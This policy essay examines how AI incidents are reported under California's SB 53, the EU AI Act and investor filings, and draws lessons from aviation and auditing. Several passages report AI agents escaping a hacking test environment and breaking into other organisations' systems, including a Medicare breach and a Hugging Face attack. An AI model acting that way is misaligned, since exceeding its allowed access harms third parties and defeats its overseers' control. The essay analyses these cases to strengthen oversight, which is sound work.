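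The company also has to judge whether the conditions are met before an outsider has seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object to this order because deciding whether a model practised deception, or whether an incident shows increased risk, often requires the information a report is supposed to produce.

Reports can become reassuring even when everyone states the facts correctly. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. If developers conclude that nothing that year qualified as a critical safety incident, Cal OES's first annual report could truthfully record none. The valve company's narrow definition of "failure" had the same effect, though in this case the legislature wrote the definition. An official who reads the total without the definition may take it as evidence that little went wrong.

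Even when an incident must be reported, the report may leave out important facts. Arnold and Llerena list questions outsiders needed answered in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. California's form requires only a short description, so OpenAI could have left the warning signs of May and June out of its report, as it did in its first public statement.

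Other definitions are wider. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment, which would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report the information most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. They would use the narrow categories only for more burdensome disclosures.

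Under a wide definition, developers would have to report many harmless events, and a small state office might overlook the serious ones among them. SB 53's short form reduces this problem because a brief notice takes little time to write or read. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to adjust the categories, so that developers could stop reporting kinds of events that everyone already understands.

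The laws also do not require developers to report incidents with smaller models, though California encourages it for models below its computing threshold. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that would also cover open models and the agents built on them. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread.

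### Reports to Brussels and voluntary deadlines

The EU AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities but not to the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office.

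The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition still requires harm, but far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

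That difference may explain why OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki. OpenAI may also have filed it as a precaution, so the filing doesn't prove that the company thought the law required one. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report but hasn't disclosed the text or when it arrived, so outsiders can't compare it with what OpenAI was telling the public at the time. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the Commission to share such information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so an American agency could in principle learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

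OpenAI has also set itself voluntary targets of six and twelve business days for reporting incidents. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 9 September, California time. If the targets are counted from 12 August, they fell on 20 and 28 August, and meeting them would have informed Services Australia between 12 and 20 days earlier. It might have heard no sooner if the count started only when the company had finished investigating. OpenAI can also change or abandon a voluntary target without breaking any law, unless it has put the target in the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

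In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, according to Mission Local. The request may be sincere, but it also suits a company that has already had to disclose a great deal. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, developers who offer information will face more scrutiny than those who don't. A law that applies to all developers removes that disadvantage.

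### What investors learn

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already tell investors about important risks and events in annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major developments. Two studies examined whether AI incidents appear in these filings, and their main results seem to conflict.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from a public database that relies on media reports. They could match 307 to 21 listed American companies, and searched each company's filings for the year after each incident. Only four filings identified the incident, and three more mentioned a legal consequence without identifying the incident that led to it. General warnings about AI were common, so the result depends heavily on what counts as disclosure.

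| What counts as disclosure | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a mention of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Also a legal consequence of the incident | 7 | 2.3% |
| Also a general warning about the same technology and the same harm | 91 | 30% |
| Also a more loosely related warning | 285 | 93% |

Chincholikar and Chawla chose the second standard and concluded that about 98% of the incidents, and 95% of the 42 most severe, remained in a "disclosure shadow". The few that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to formal proceedings. General Motors, for example, reported an impact of about $478 million related to Cruise.

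Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. They called an incident "covered" if the company had warned of the same type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing, which was true of 845 incidents, or 44.5%. One was a conversation in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It counts as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about that type of risk both before and after. The later filing did not have to mention the incident for it to count.

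So an incident that the second study counts as "covered" because of the warning would still be in the "shadow" in the first. The studies agree closely on how often companies report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

General warnings have become more common. For 68% of incidents in 2022, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. The share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But when a company had already warned about a risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. A warning that AI agents "could" cause harm is misleading if the company knows they already have. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Meta, which added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

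Neither study shows that companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. One misleading chatbot answer matters little to Alphabet's value. The same standard limits how useful filings are to safety regulators. In the second study, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, which seldom cost the company anything. Both studies also leave out private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but it was not in their sample.

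Disclosure to investors can still improve safety when it is specific. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records show actual violations, whereas the typical AI filing lists things that might go wrong.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in the summer. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that there were at least 80 incidents and that the company misled consumers. No court has yet tested these allegations.

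A claim that OpenAI misled consumers does not depend on SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. The state can compare what OpenAI told its customers with what the company knew, even if none of the 80 alleged incidents fits those categories. The count of 80 depends on what the state treats as one incident, because a single test run may involve hundreds of agents and several websites.

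The lawsuit could also produce better evidence than the reporting laws. If it goes ahead, the state can demand dated internal emails, drafts and logs, which are needed to tell whether OpenAI discovered something late or withheld it. But this evidence would arrive long after the events, and OpenAI may settle before the public sees it, as Boeing did before any trial.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

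Independent evaluators can examine a developer's records much sooner than a court can. But in METR's August investigation, OpenAI set the dates and the limits of what METR could examine. In November 2026, independent evaluators piloted a more regular arrangement inside AI laboratories. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to give assessors access, so a developer that grants access for a pilot can later withdraw it.

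An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone else checks their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes how polluting factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

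The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show whether independent payment would have been enough without the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether an AI model has deceived its developer. Still, an evaluator whom the developer selects, and who needs its goodwill to be invited back, is more like the old auditors than the new ones. Regulators in Illinois, where audits will be compulsory, could copy the experiment by assigning auditors and checking a random sample of their work.

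Publishing an evaluator's results may matter as much as giving the evaluator access. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made those gaps public. A developer that can edit or withhold an evaluator's report faces less public pressure to fix what the evaluator finds.

### Protection for employees

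An employee may know about an incident long before any evaluator does. Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not receive it.

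These rules could help a warning skip several layers of management, as the direct channel in the earlier calculation did. But SB 53's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep California's general whistleblower protection. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill. The list of recipients does not include journalists, so the law would not cover the employees who reportedly told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks.

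The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. If an event falls outside the definition, failing to report it doesn't violate the reporting duty, so an employee who discloses it needs another ground for protection, such as a misleading public statement or a breach of the company's safety framework.

Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ from those industries in other ways, and the invoices left by fraud against the government are easier to interpret than an AI agent's logs. SB 53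 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case, but it offers no reward for reporting.

### What aviation did about near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

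The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the programme in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA staff remove identifying details before they add a report to the public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

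The ASRS has received more than two million reports, most of them about events that hurt nobody. That volume is evidence that people will report near misses under such terms, but it doesn't show how many go unreported. NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to calculate how often a problem occurs. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other dangerous industries showing that confidential, non-punitive channels can strongly affect the number of recorded incidents. The pilots in Tamuz's study also reported more when an onboard computer had already recorded the deviation, so confidentiality works best when there is also some chance that the incident will be discovered anyway.

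California's portal for AI incidents is confidential, but it resembles the FAA's first attempt at a reporting system more than NASA's ASRS. Cal OES can pass reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 contains no guarantee of leniency for developers that report promptly. Reporting under the law also depends on the company, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. An AI version of the ASRS could accept reports directly from test engineers and on-call staff, including the people who saw OpenAI's message board in May and June.

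AI incident reports would be much harder to anonymize than the aviation reports NASA collects. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report about a missed altitude could come from any of them. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of agents escaping a hacking test might identify the developer even with the names removed. NASA's method would work better for AI if a reporting system shared technical lessons quickly and kept the full accounts for investigators.

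### Will companies stop looking?

If finding a problem creates a duty to report it, a developer may prefer not to find it. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company whose duty starts with a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly. A duty to report incidents once they are found likewise gives developers a reason not to search old logs for them, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

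Suppose a developer's logs contain an incident nobody has noticed. If the developer finds and reports it, the investigation and bad publicity will cost $2 million. If the developer doesn't look, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find the incident, causing a $10 million scandal. The expected cost of not looking is therefore $1 million, so the developer can expect to save money by not looking.

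| Chance that outsiders find it | Expected cost of not looking | Cost of looking and reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $2 million | Not looking |
| 30% | $3 million | $2 million | Looking |
| 10%, with lenient treatment of self-reports | $1 million | $0.5 million | Looking |

A larger fine for failing to report a known incident would not change the first row. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not start for a developer that has not looked. A larger fine might even give developers more reason not to look, since a company that finds an incident and then misses the deadline could have to pay it.

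The second row depends on people outside the company, such as the researchers who traced OpenAI's agents through public archives, or evaluators with access to the logs. The third row is closer to aviation, where pilots who report incidents can receive leniency. Under such a system, a company could report promptly each time and never fix the cause. The FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders, and a rule for AI could similarly withdraw leniency after a second incident of the same kind.

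Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid bad news by testing less. They also favour regular reports on unreleased models, so that the duty to report would not depend on any single discovery or launch date. For most incidents, developers could send a short notice at once and a full account after dealing with the damage. Companies might also combine and anonymise some reports, but this would protect them less than it protects pilots because there are so few developers.

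SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and penalises them if they don't follow their own procedures. But because each developer writes its own procedures, one that promises to search every log each week takes on more legal risk than one that promises to respond to alerts "as appropriate". A minimum standard for searching logs would remove the advantage of making the vaguer promise, and an auditor could test compliance by planting a few incidents in the logs and checking whether the developer finds them.
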